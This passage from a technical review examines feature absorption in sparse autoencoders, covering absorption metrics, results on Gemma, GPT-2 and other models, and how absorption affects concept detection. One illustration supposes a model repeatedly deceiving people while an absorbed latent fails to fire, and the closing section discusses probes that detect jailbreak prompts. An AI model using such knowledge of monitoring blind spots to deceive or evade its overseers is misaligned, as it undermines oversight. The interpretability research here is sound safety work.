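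The two ablations are the strongest evidence that absorbed information survives. A probe shows that a researcher can read the first letter from an activation, but the model might not use the same direction. A cosine shows that a latent writes partly in the probe's direction, but the amount could be too small to matter. The ablations show that the S component of latent 1085 is enough for the model to answer correctly, and that the rest of the activation isn't enough once the whole latent is removed. They don't show what would happen if only the S component were removed, since later layers might be able to recover the letter from the word's identity.

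The experiment also doesn't show whether the SAE's reconstruction is sufficient by itself. When Chanin and colleagues insert an SAE into the model, they add back the error term, the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. This keeps the model's behaviour unchanged until they ablate something. But if the reconstruction lacked part of the S direction, the error term would supply it, so the experiment wouldn't reveal the gap.

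Such gaps are plausible because the error term contains information that models use. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which made the model worse at predicting text. The paper split the error into two parts: the part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and the rest. Restoring either part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

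Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer for many words by turning off the main latent for the true first letter and setting the main latent for a random letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7–9, this often worked, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. We'd expect this if absorbing latents still supplied the true letter on the tokens where the edit failed, although other explanations are possible.

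### The original absorption rate

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" example into a procedure, which they apply to each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the latent that best predicts the letter, and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
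2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on these tokens. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which approximates the effect from the model's sensitivity to each latent.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

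The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The thresholds come from inspecting examples. Chanin and colleagues report that any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, as does any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold is mainly a quick way to exclude irrelevant latents. The metric is convincing because of its ablation requirement, since passing the cosine threshold would be weak evidence by itself. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a cosine above 0.025 about 12% of the time.

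By around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect on that answer, so the absorption metric would miss absorption even if it were common. Chanin and colleagues therefore report results only up to layer 17, though they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

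They applied the metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, with large differences between letters and no obvious pattern across layers. They also trained a few SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in the SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on both models and in the TopK SAEs trained on Llama. These results show that absorption isn't peculiar to Gemma Scope, but there were too few SAEs to compare the designs.

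The rate can depend heavily on sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* used a related criterion at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found average rates of 22–32% in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20–40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

The original metric probably underestimates absorption. It ignores tokens where the main latent still fires weakly, or where several latents together replace it. An appendix to *A is for Absorption* suggests ways to include these cases, and a later benchmark uses them.

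### Counting partial and shared absorption

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including a revised absorption score. Looking at individual cases, they found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared between latents, or both. They also replaced the ablations with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction, so that the score would work at every layer.

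Let p be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The amount of p in an activation x is x·p, which we can split by where it comes from:

x·p = M + A + N + b·p + e·p.

M is the contribution of the main latents. A is the total from other latents that add to p, and N is the total from those that subtract from it. The last two terms come from the decoder's offset b and the reconstruction error e. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is less than x·p, the absorption score for that token is

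A / (A + M).

Otherwise the score is zero. An SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (The benchmark reports 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.)

In the toy example of partial absorption, where the absorbing latent supplied about 78% of the parent, the revised score is 78%. The original metric wouldn't count this case because the parent latent still fires.

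The revised method has optional thresholds for how large the other latents' contribution must be and how closely those latents must align with the probe. But the published settings make both thresholds as loose as possible, so any positive contribution counts. The table below uses invented numbers, with x·p = 10 in each case and no contribution from N or b.

| Case | Main latents (M) | Other latents (A) | Error (e·p) | Absorption score |
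|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Partial absorption | 4 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| Full absorption | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Feature mostly missing | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 100% |

In the last case, the SAE has lost 95% of the feature, but the score is the same as when another latent preserves all of it, because the formula divides by what the latents contribute rather than by what the activation contained. From a high score we can therefore infer that the main latents contribute little of the feature, but not that other latents contribute the rest.

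Karvonen and colleagues tested seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, absorption got worse as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where the change was minor. A Matryoshka SAE is trained as a series of nested dictionaries, so the smallest has to reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents. A higher L0 reduced absorption, as in the earlier results.

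ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores of the seven designs. However, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested ReLU and TopK SAEs from the same collection, and counted absorption only when another latent supplied at least 40% of the probe direction. By that standard, no ReLU SAE showed more than 7.8% absorption, far below the sparsest wide TopK SAEs. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, no latent represented the letter well, and other latents didn't compensate. Such failures would count as severe absorption under the revised score (last row of the table), which probably explains part of the difference.

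### From first letters to weekdays and countries

Spelling is easy to test, but it's an unusual kind of concept. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the measurements to ten families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected natural occurrences of 4–16 members of each family and trained linear probes to recognise the family from GPT-2 small's activations. They then checked whether the main latents for each family account for the family's direction on each example.

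They report two measures, both with stricter thresholds than the benchmark's published settings. "Mean absorption" is the average share that comes from other latents when the main latents fall short. It counts at most three other latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, which together must supply at least 40% of the probe direction in the activation. "Full absorption" is the share of examples where all the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40%.

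They compared three existing designs with their own, SASA, which replaces individual latents with groups that switch on together. The table gives results for dictionaries with 24,576 decoder directions and an L0 of 120. In SASA, each group has six directions.

| Design | First letters: mean | First letters: full | Families: mean | Families: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
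| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |

The family results suggest that absorption isn't specific to spelling. By this measure, other latents supply about half of the SAE's representation of a family in the three existing designs. These estimates are rough, since the mean family score for TopK had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs.

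SASA has an advantage on families because the test scores each group of directions as one unit. Six directions can represent both "weekday" and what distinguishes Monday from Tuesday more easily than one can. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%. On first letters, where they scored each direction separately, the same change raised absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

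In families, absorption is also harder to separate from splitting. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each country and none for countries in general. The procedure adds country latents to the main set only while each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. Once the set covers half of the examples without false alarms, a country that accounts for 2% of them would raise F1 by less than 0.02. The procedure would leave out that country's latent and could count its examples as absorbed, even though there is no general latent that could have exceptions.

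The family test has no ablations either. A latent for "Tuesday" will naturally point partly along a direction shared by all weekdays, but we don't know whether GPT-2 uses that direction to recognise weekdays. The evidence that the information survives in a usable form is therefore weaker here than for "short".

Some results from GPT-2 also conflict with the trend in Gemma. As L0 rose from 60 to 240, mean first-letter absorption increased from 9.1% to 32.4% in BatchTopK SAEs and from 17.9% to 52.1% in Matryoshka SAEs. In TopK SAEs, the mean also rose, but full absorption fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. The reason isn't clear. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns in Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, and suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. The claim that sparser SAEs absorb more may therefore not hold for every model and metric.

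Dalili and Mahdavi also tested a published ReLU SAE for the larger model Mistral-7B. Its mean first-letter absorption was 66.1%, but its full absorption was 17.0%. Most of the absorption seems to be partial, with the main latents still firing but accounting for too little of the letter. SASA's mean absorption was 25.9% and its full absorption was 4.4%. The two SAEs also differed in width, training data and sparsity, so SASA's design may not explain the whole difference.

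### The cases that the metrics leave out

The original metric counts a case as absorption only if another latent carries the feature when the main latent is silent. The feature's presence elsewhere in every counted case is therefore partly true by definition, and these cases alone can't show how often the information survives when the main latent is silent.

There may be many excluded cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's latent met the paper's criterion for absorption. In some of the other 81%, the SAE may have left the letter in the error term. In others, several latents may each have supplied a little of it, or the model may have represented it so weakly that there was little to preserve. The absorption rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

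Even when another latent replaces the main one, it may contribute the wrong amount. The same paper lists eight S-tokens on which a single latent does this, such as "stal" and "stasis". That latent's contribution along the probe direction is 1.14 to 2.05 times the amount in the original activation. Unless other parts of the SAE cancel the excess, the reconstruction exaggerates how strongly the model represents the letter.

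### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would include every token on which the probe detects the feature but the main latents do not fire, whether or not another latent compensates. It would then replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the error term. If both the probe and the model can still identify the first letter, the reconstruction has preserved the information.

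Both checks are necessary. The probe could succeed on a reconstruction that contains the right direction at a strength the model doesn't handle well. The model could also succeed without the probe's direction, by working out the first letter from the word's identity.

The test also needs a comparison group, because SAEs lose some information everywhere. The natural choice is tokens on which the main latent fires, matched for how strongly the original activation represents the letter. Without matching, we might attribute errors to the silent latent when the model barely represents the word's spelling in the first place. If the reconstruction worked equally well in both groups, that would be good evidence that a silent latent doesn't hurt the model's performance on this task. If it failed mainly where no other latent compensates, absorption itself might be harmless, but a silent latent would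 still often mean that the SAE had lost the feature.

Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest measurements replace activations with reconstructions and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. SAEs often do well on this measure. The TopK SAEs that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 score 99.6%, where 100% means the model predicts as well as it did with the original activations and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. But the first letter of a word rarely matters for predicting the next one, so an SAE could lose that information on many tokens and still score almost as high.

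The test wouldn't require training new SAEs. Computing the revised absorption score already involves calculating x·p and the latents' contributions for each token, so finding how much of the probe direction is missing from the reconstruction takes only one more subtraction. Checking the model's answers would take more computation, and it would work only in layers where the model still needs the information at the word's own position.

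## Are absorbing latents special cases of what they absorb?

The arguments that absorption is optimal assume that the absorbing latent tracks a special case of the parent feature, as "short" is a special case of "starts with S". If what it tracks also occurs without the parent, the latent may write the parent's direction where it doesn't belong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested this assumption on Gemma 2 2B and found that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the absorbed letter.

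### Latents as sets of tokens

The researchers took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They put each one into the spelling prompt after two random examples and recorded the activation after layer 12. They then ran these activations through 36 SAEs from SAEBench, one ReLU and one TopK SAE for each combination of three widths and six sparsity levels.

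The method, formal concept analysis, represents each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires and each letter as the set of tokens that start with it. It then arranges these sets by which ones contain others. Exact containment is rare in real data, so one set counts as contained in another if at least 70% of its tokens are also in the other.

A letter's parent latents include the one whose encoder best matches the letter's linear probe and any others that clearly improve the match. The paper calls a latent absorbing if it supplies at least 40% of the probe direction when the parents don't activate, on at least three test tokens. The test set is a random fifth of the vocabulary.

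### What absorbing latents fire on

By this definition, 31 of the 36 SAEs had absorbing latents, 7,067 in total. None of these lay inside its parent latent, and in 99.99% of cases neither contained the other. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts rather than a child concept inside its parent.

A perfect hierarchy would also produce that result, so it isn't decisive. When absorption is complete, the parent latent never fires when the absorbing latent does, so the inputs that activate the absorbing latent can't be a subset of those that activate the parent.

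Mutual exclusion isn't a good sign of absorption. The forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* searched Gemma Scope SAEs for pairs of latents that affect a later SAE in similar ways but never fire on the same token. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated, and others were latents for two different single tokens, which can never fire together anyway.

Tokens that don't start with the letter are much better evidence, because a latent for a true child of "starts with S" fires only on S-words, whether or not it has absorbed anything. The figure of about half comes from the paper's count of these tokens in the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption.

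The definition favours broad latents. If a latent fires on six spellings of one word, the chance that three or more of them are in the test set is about 10%, so latents like the one for "short" will mostly be missing from the 7,067. But this bias can't explain the result, because in the wider, sparser TopK SAEs the latents that did qualify account for at least half of the tokens the parents miss.

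Most of the absorbing latents track a word or word stem, often with its translations. One fires on "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", and another on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". These latents track meaning across languages, so the words they fire on often start with different letters. An absorbing latent typically absorbs only about 1% of the tokens its parent misses. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them account for half of the absorption.

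### The "st" latent

The paper's main example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its parent latent for S, latent 3477, fires on 77% of the tokens that start with S, and 76% of the tokens it fires on start with S. It misses 682 of the S-tokens in the test set. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306.

Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of them start with S. The others contain "st" later in the token, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". So the latent seems to track the letters "st" anywhere in a token. This concept overlaps with "starts with S" on tokens such as "stal" and "stasis", where the "st" latent fires instead of the parent.

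Latent 2108 is not a strict child of "starts with S", because 44% of its tokens lack that parent feature. In the toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, a share of 5% was enough to weaken absorption. The two-feature proof would apply if the SAE had a latent for tokens that *start* with "st", since that latent would be a strict child.

### Does absorption still lose nothing?

A latent adds the same decoder direction wherever it fires. Latent 2108's direction has a cosine of 0.48 with the "starts with S" probe, about four times the value for the "short" latent. It therefore adds a sizable "starts with S" component both on "stasis", where that is correct, and on "RestController", which starts with R. Similarly, a "love" latent that adds "starts with L" on "love" would also add some of it on "amor".

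This suggests that absorption isn't necessarily lossless, but that is an inference, because the paper didn't measure reconstruction on tokens that don't start with the letter. The extra S direction might do no harm, since Gemma's own activation could contain some of it on a token with an S near the start, or other latents could cancel it. We could check this by comparing how much of the probe direction is in the activation and in the reconstruction, on tokens that don't start with the letter but where absorbing latents fire.

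Overlap also affects when absorption is optimal. The following calculation isn't from the paper. Suppose that "starts with S" and "contains st" are perpendicular directions p and c, both of strength 1, and that 44% of "st" tokens don't start with S. The table gives averages over the "st" tokens, with an L0 penalty of weight λ.

| Code | Latents needed | Latents active | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
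| Separate "s" and "st" latents | 2 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56λ |
| "st" latent absorbs, "s" latent silent | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 + λ |
| One latent for "st" at the start, another for "st" elsewhere, and an "s" latent for the rest | 3 | 1 | 0 | λ |

In a strict hierarchy, absorption has a lower loss than separate latents at any positive penalty λ. Here it needs λ above about 0.32, because the absorbing latent makes errors. Even with the best possible direction, it reconstructs c alone as 0.47p + 0.68c, which adds almost half a unit of p when p is absent. A TopK SAE has no λ, but absorption there involves a similar trade-off between errors on some tokens and a free slot on others.

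The last row shows that overlap doesn't have to cause errors if the dictionary has room for another latent. The forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proves this for two perpendicular features of fixed strength that sometimes coincide, such as "deception" and "Monday". An SAE can learn three latents, "deception but not on Monday", "Monday without deception" and "deception on Monday". The reconstruction is then exact, and no more than one of the three is ever active at a time. Latent 2108 doesn't fit this pattern because it fires on "st" both at the start and elsewhere.

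### How many of the misses are absorption?

Besides the 19% already mentioned, the paper gives a second figure for the share of missed tokens that other latents absorb, 50–71%. The two figures cover different SAEs and different misses.

| Share absorbed | SAEs | Missed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | Overall figure for the study | Letter tokens missed by the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter |
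| 50–71% | TopK with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less | Letter tokens missed by all of the letter's parent latents |

The higher figure comes from the SAEs where absorption is most common. The lower one includes dense SAEs with almost no absorption, and ReLU SAEs in which no other latent fires in place of the silent one. The lower figure is also limited to cases where a latent covers most of the letter's tokens, which probably excludes some of the worst cases. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a narrower latent fires without any parent on 35% of a letter's tokens, so the parents can't cover 70% of a typical letter's tokens.

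Many of the other misses seem to come from the language model. The latent for B misses Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", and the latent for M misses those with "meN-". Even among the missed verbs that the probe classifies correctly, other latents absorb only 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 "meN-" verbs. The paper attributes these misses to Gemma encoding the verbs' first letter weakly. More generally, when a latent covers a letter but also fires on many other tokens, the probe identifies a median of 97% of the letter tokens on which the latent fires, but only 36% of those the latent misses.

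In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the parent latents fire on only 9–70% of the letter's tokens. No other latent makes up for these misses, so the plain miss rate correlates only weakly with the absorption rate across all the SAEs (0.15). The correlation rises to 0.95 when we count only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fires. Low recall alone is therefore poor evidence of absorption.

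### Hierarchy appears as L0 rises

The absorption rates given earlier for the widest TopK SAEs fall from 22–32% at an L0 of 20–40 to at most 2.4% at an L0 of 160 or more. The next table shows how the relation between parent and child latents changes across three of these SAEs. A child latent here is any non-parent latent with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
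|---|---|---|---|
| Letter tokens on which a child fires and no parent does | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the main parent latent's tokens that start with the letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters with at least half of their tokens in the main parent latent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 160, the latents form something like the expected hierarchy, since the parent usually fires along with the child. The value of 0.99 at an L0 of 640 is weaker evidence of a hierarchy. At that L0, the parent latent for a typical letter fires on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters, so it would fire alongside almost anything.

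*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes absorption, hierarchy and latents with many meanings as one relation seen at three levels of sparsity. This helps in reading the table, but each column is a separately trained SAE, so nobody has observed a particular pair of latents move through the three levels.

With one SAE per setting, we also can't tell how much the results depend on the random seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that for several SAEBench measures, training similar SAEs with a new seed changed which one scored best. The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses a specific failure, not overall quality. A fall from over 20% to under 3% is probably too large to be seed noise, but small differences between neighbouring settings might be.

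### Why the parent latent stays silent

An SAE's encoder computes a raw score for each latent, called the pre-activation. A ReLU latent fires whenever this score is positive. In a TopK SAE, the score must also be among the K highest for that token. A TopK latent that doesn't fire may therefore still have a positive score, because K other latents scored higher.

An absorbed parent usually has a positive score that is too low for it to fire. In the TopK SAEs with K = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, so the parent's encoder still detects the letter to some extent. For K of 80 or more, though, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, which is in the top 1–4% of all latents but far below the cut-off. Letting a few more latents fire on these tokens therefore wouldn't make the parent fire.

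Absorption in a TopK SAE doesn't require the exact cancellation in the toy account, because the parent latent only has to rank below the top k latents to stay inactive.

In ReLU SAEs, an inactive parent latent must have a score of zero or less, as in the toy account, but its score still ranked in the top 0.3–3% of all latents.

The paper also found that the encoder directions of parents and children are nearly perpendicular, which is compatible with parents having many small exceptions. In the toy account, the parent and child encoders have a cosine of −0.71. But if one parent encoder subtracts 79 perpendicular children of equal size, its cosine with each is only −1/√80, or about −0.11.

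### Is the human label wrong?

One could object that latent 3477 never meant "starts with S", so it is wrong not to fire on "stasis" only by a standard that people imposed. The paper leans towards this view. It notes that the absorption rate is defined relative to a human label, and describes absorption as a mismatch between that label and what the latent covers.

There is good evidence that the labels are wrong. The paper compares each letter with the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of that letter's tokens. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs were a close match. In 55%, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as the letter has. The extra tokens often had the letter in second position, so the paper suggests the label "the letter near the start".

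Even that description is only approximate. Simple descriptions of this kind, and rules written by a language model, reached an F1 of only 0.55–0.65 against these latents on the whole vocabulary. The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the B begins the second word of a compound and isn't very near the start.

However, a broader label doesn't explain why a latent skips some tokens, only why it fires on extra ones. "Stasis" has an S as near the start as possible, and the probe finds the first letter in Gemma's activation. A correct label for latent 3477 would still have to list exceptions, such as many tokens with "st".

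The objection is stronger against the idea that SAEs should reproduce human hierarchies at all. Tokens that start with "tw" also start with T, but in the SAE with 4,000 latents, the narrowest latent that covers them is the one for W. Similarly, for word meanings, neither latent contained the other in 60% of comparisons between a list such as weekdays and a broader group such as time, compared with 13% when the researchers replaced the list with a random part of the group.

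Starting from the latents gives a better match with human categories. The researchers paired latents with the smallest latent that contained them, and used a language model to test whether one was a kind of the other. When the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the 40 pairs passed. For example, a latent for news media contained latents for Reuters and CNN. But the researchers pooled latents from all 36 SAEs, so paired latents may come from different SAEs. The pairs therefore don't show that a single SAE can keep a parent active alongside its children.

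The spelling results come from isolated vocabulary items, so they may not carry over to features that depend on context. The count also gives a rare token like "RestController" the same weight as a common word, whereas SAE training weights tokens by how often they occur in text. The share of an absorbing latent's activity that falls outside the letter could therefore be higher or lower than half in ordinary use. The researchers set the 70% threshold by hand and only partly checked other values. They added the counts of second-place letters after seeing their first results.

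## What does absorption cost someone who uses the latents?

How much absorption harms someone depends on how they use the latents. It is a serious problem if they conclude that a concept is absent because one latent didn't activate, and almost no problem if they use the whole reconstruction. SAEs have often given disappointing results on several practical tasks, but none of the studies discussed here varied absorption while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how much absorption contributed to those results.

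### Detecting a concept with one latent

Suppose a concept occurs 1,000 times in some text, and on 35% of those occurrences its latent is silent while another latent supplies its direction. The concept's own latent then fires on at most 650 of them, so its recall is at most 65%, and lower if it also misses cases for other reasons. This isn't an extreme example, since *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found the same share for first letters in a wide, sparse TopK SAE. (A 35% score on SAEBench's absorption measure wouldn't imply the same recall, because that score also counts cases where the latent fires too weakly.)

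*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a latent that fires on seven of ten S-words while other latents fully compensate on the other three, and argues that these three aren't "pure false negatives". That is a fair description of the SAE, which still represents the letter, but someone who reads only that latent misses three of the ten S-words.

The misses also fall on particular subtypes of the concept, which makes them worse than random misses. The table compares two latents with the same overall recall, one that misses cases at random and one that misses every case of certain subtypes.

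| | Random misses | Absorbed subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on all 1,000 occurrences | 65% | 65% |
| Recall on an absorbed subtype | 65% | 0% |
| Chance of missing all of five cases of the same subtype | 0.5% | 35% |
| Recall if the absorbed subtypes grow to 70% of occurrences | 65% | 30% |

In the third row, each subtype's assumed chance of coming up is proportional to its frequency. If a model deceives people in the same way five times, a latent with random misses will almost certainly fire at least once, but an absorbed latent has a 35% chance of never firing.

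The last row matters to anyone who uses a latent to count. If the misses were random, we could estimate the recall (0.65) from a labelled sample and divide the count by it. With absorption, the same correction would turn 300 detections into an estimate of 462, when the true number is 1,000.

Absorption doesn't add false positives to the parent latent, though. Someone who wants a few hundred examples of a concept can still use the latent to find them, as long as the examples don't need to be representative.

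### Why a latent's examples hide the gap

People usually label a latent from the text on which it fires most strongly, so "short" can't appear among the examples for latent 6510. Looking at more examples doesn't help, since they are all cases where the latent fired. Chanin and colleagues point out that even the more rigorous earlier studies mostly measured precision (the share of a latent's firings that fit its label) and seldom measured recall.

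Automated labelling includes some text on which the latent doesn't fire, but that text is random and seldom contains the cases missed through absorption. In the usual procedure, described by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in a progress report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, a language model receives examples at various firing strengths along with random non-activating text. It writes a label, then tries to predict how strongly the latent fires on new text. If a concept occurs on one token in 1,000 and the latent misses 35% of its occurrences through absorption, only about one in 2,900 non-activating tokens is a miss. A sample of 100 such tokens has about a 3% chance of including a miss.

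Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall more directly and without labels. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts on which the latent fires, asked for ten similar ones, and checked whether the latent fired on those too. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, they found that among 1,347 latents scoring at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the new texts on which the latent had not fired with the originals and rated 79% as indistinguishable, compared with 83% for texts on which the latent had fired.

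So about 6% of the latents that looked interpretable had a serious gap. But the test probably misses many cases of absorption. If a "math" latent never fires on algebra, its 15 examples contain no algebra, and the language model may not write any. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs because they were too rare or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text.

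The failures they did find may have causes other than absorption. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Absorption also gets worse with width and sparsity, so it could explain both trends. But sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, where Karvonen and colleagues found little change in absorption over a similar range of widths, so something else must lower sensitivity in at least some SAEs.

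*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In SAEs trained on artificial data, some latents that fired when two features appeared separately went silent when the features appeared together, while few latents fired unexpectedly. Absorption would also silence latents this way, but the paper suggests hedging as the cause.

### Could people read the absorbing latents too?

Because the missing cases are still in the SAE, a defender of absorption could reply that a careful user should read the absorbing latents as well. The first difficulty is that there are many of them, about 79 per letter in the TopK SAE with the 35% absorption rate. Reading the 26 most important would recover half of the absorbed cases and raise recall from 65% to about 82%.

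Many absorbing latents also fire on text that doesn't fit the concept. Suppose the parent latent has no false alarms, and half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fire lack the concept. A detector that fires whenever the parent or any absorbing latent does would find all 1,000 occurrences but add about 350 false alarms, for a precision of 74%.

Finding the absorbing latents is also difficult, since the standard method needs a linear probe that could itself serve as the detector.

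In the search of Gemma Scope SAEs mentioned earlier, the researchers tried to find absorption without using labels. They reasoned that a parent latent and an absorbing latent both write the parent's direction, so ablating either one should affect some of the same latents in a later SAE. They took pairs of latents that hadn't fired together in about a million prompts and compared the effects of ablating each latent by cosine similarity. They hoped the scores would form two clusters, one for absorption and one for unrelated pairs, but the scores formed only one, with plausible cases of absorption at both ends. Some pairs also fired together when the researchers wrote a suitable prompt.

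Even in theory, the method fails when the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way. Ablating the first SAE's "short" latent then affects only the later SAE's "short" latent, and ablating its "starts with S" latent affects only the later "starts with S" latent. The two effects don't overlap, so the search finds nothing.

A simpler way to avoid labels may be to measure the activation along the parent's decoder direction, regardless of whether the latent fires. In the two-feature example, absorption changes the parent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction as p, so this measurement gives 1 for both p and p + c. In a real model, overlapping features would add noise and the parent's decoder direction may be distorted, so the method would need testing against a probe before anyone relied on it.

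### Does absorption explain why linear probes do better?

Chanin and colleagues compared the best latent for each letter with a linear probe, and no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes' average F1. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, as we'd expect from absorption, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. The high-L0 latents fired too often, so absorption can't be the only reason that latents make poor detectors.

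In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 latents, and compared it with five methods that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly. The SAE classifiers performed best on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also had no advantage on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

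SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, as we would expect if absorption made classifiers worse. But width made little difference, even though absorption usually increases with width. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. The newest was the Matryoshka SAE, which Smith and colleagues credit with substantial progress on absorption. If absorption were the main problem, we might expect that progress to produce better classifiers. However, a classifier with 16 latents can include several absorbing latents, so this test is less sensitive to absorption than reading a single latent would be.

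One of their failures does look like absorption. A latent for mentions of living rooms identified them in English with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one). On prompts translated into French, the AUC was 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A latent for French text may have absorbed the concept, or the original latent may have represented only the English phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test whether another latent supplied the "living room" direction in French, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

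Smith and colleagues studied one task that matters more for safety, detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did not fit even the training examples well. About 20 latents together fit them well and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

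Part of this gap can't come from lossless absorption. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation. Moving a feature from one latent to another leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the SAE must have lost or distorted information the probe uses. The single latent's failure could involve absorption, but it could also mean that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues list absorption among the known flaws of SAEs and suggest several explanations for their results, including missing directions and latents that track accidental features of the training data. They think a mix is likely and don't try to separate the explanations.

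In a comment on the report, Sam Marks questioned whether such comparisons test SAEs at all. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier restricted to a few understandable concepts needn't generalise better. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model or because the SAEs are bad. On either view, losing to a probe doesn't by itself show that absorption is the cause.

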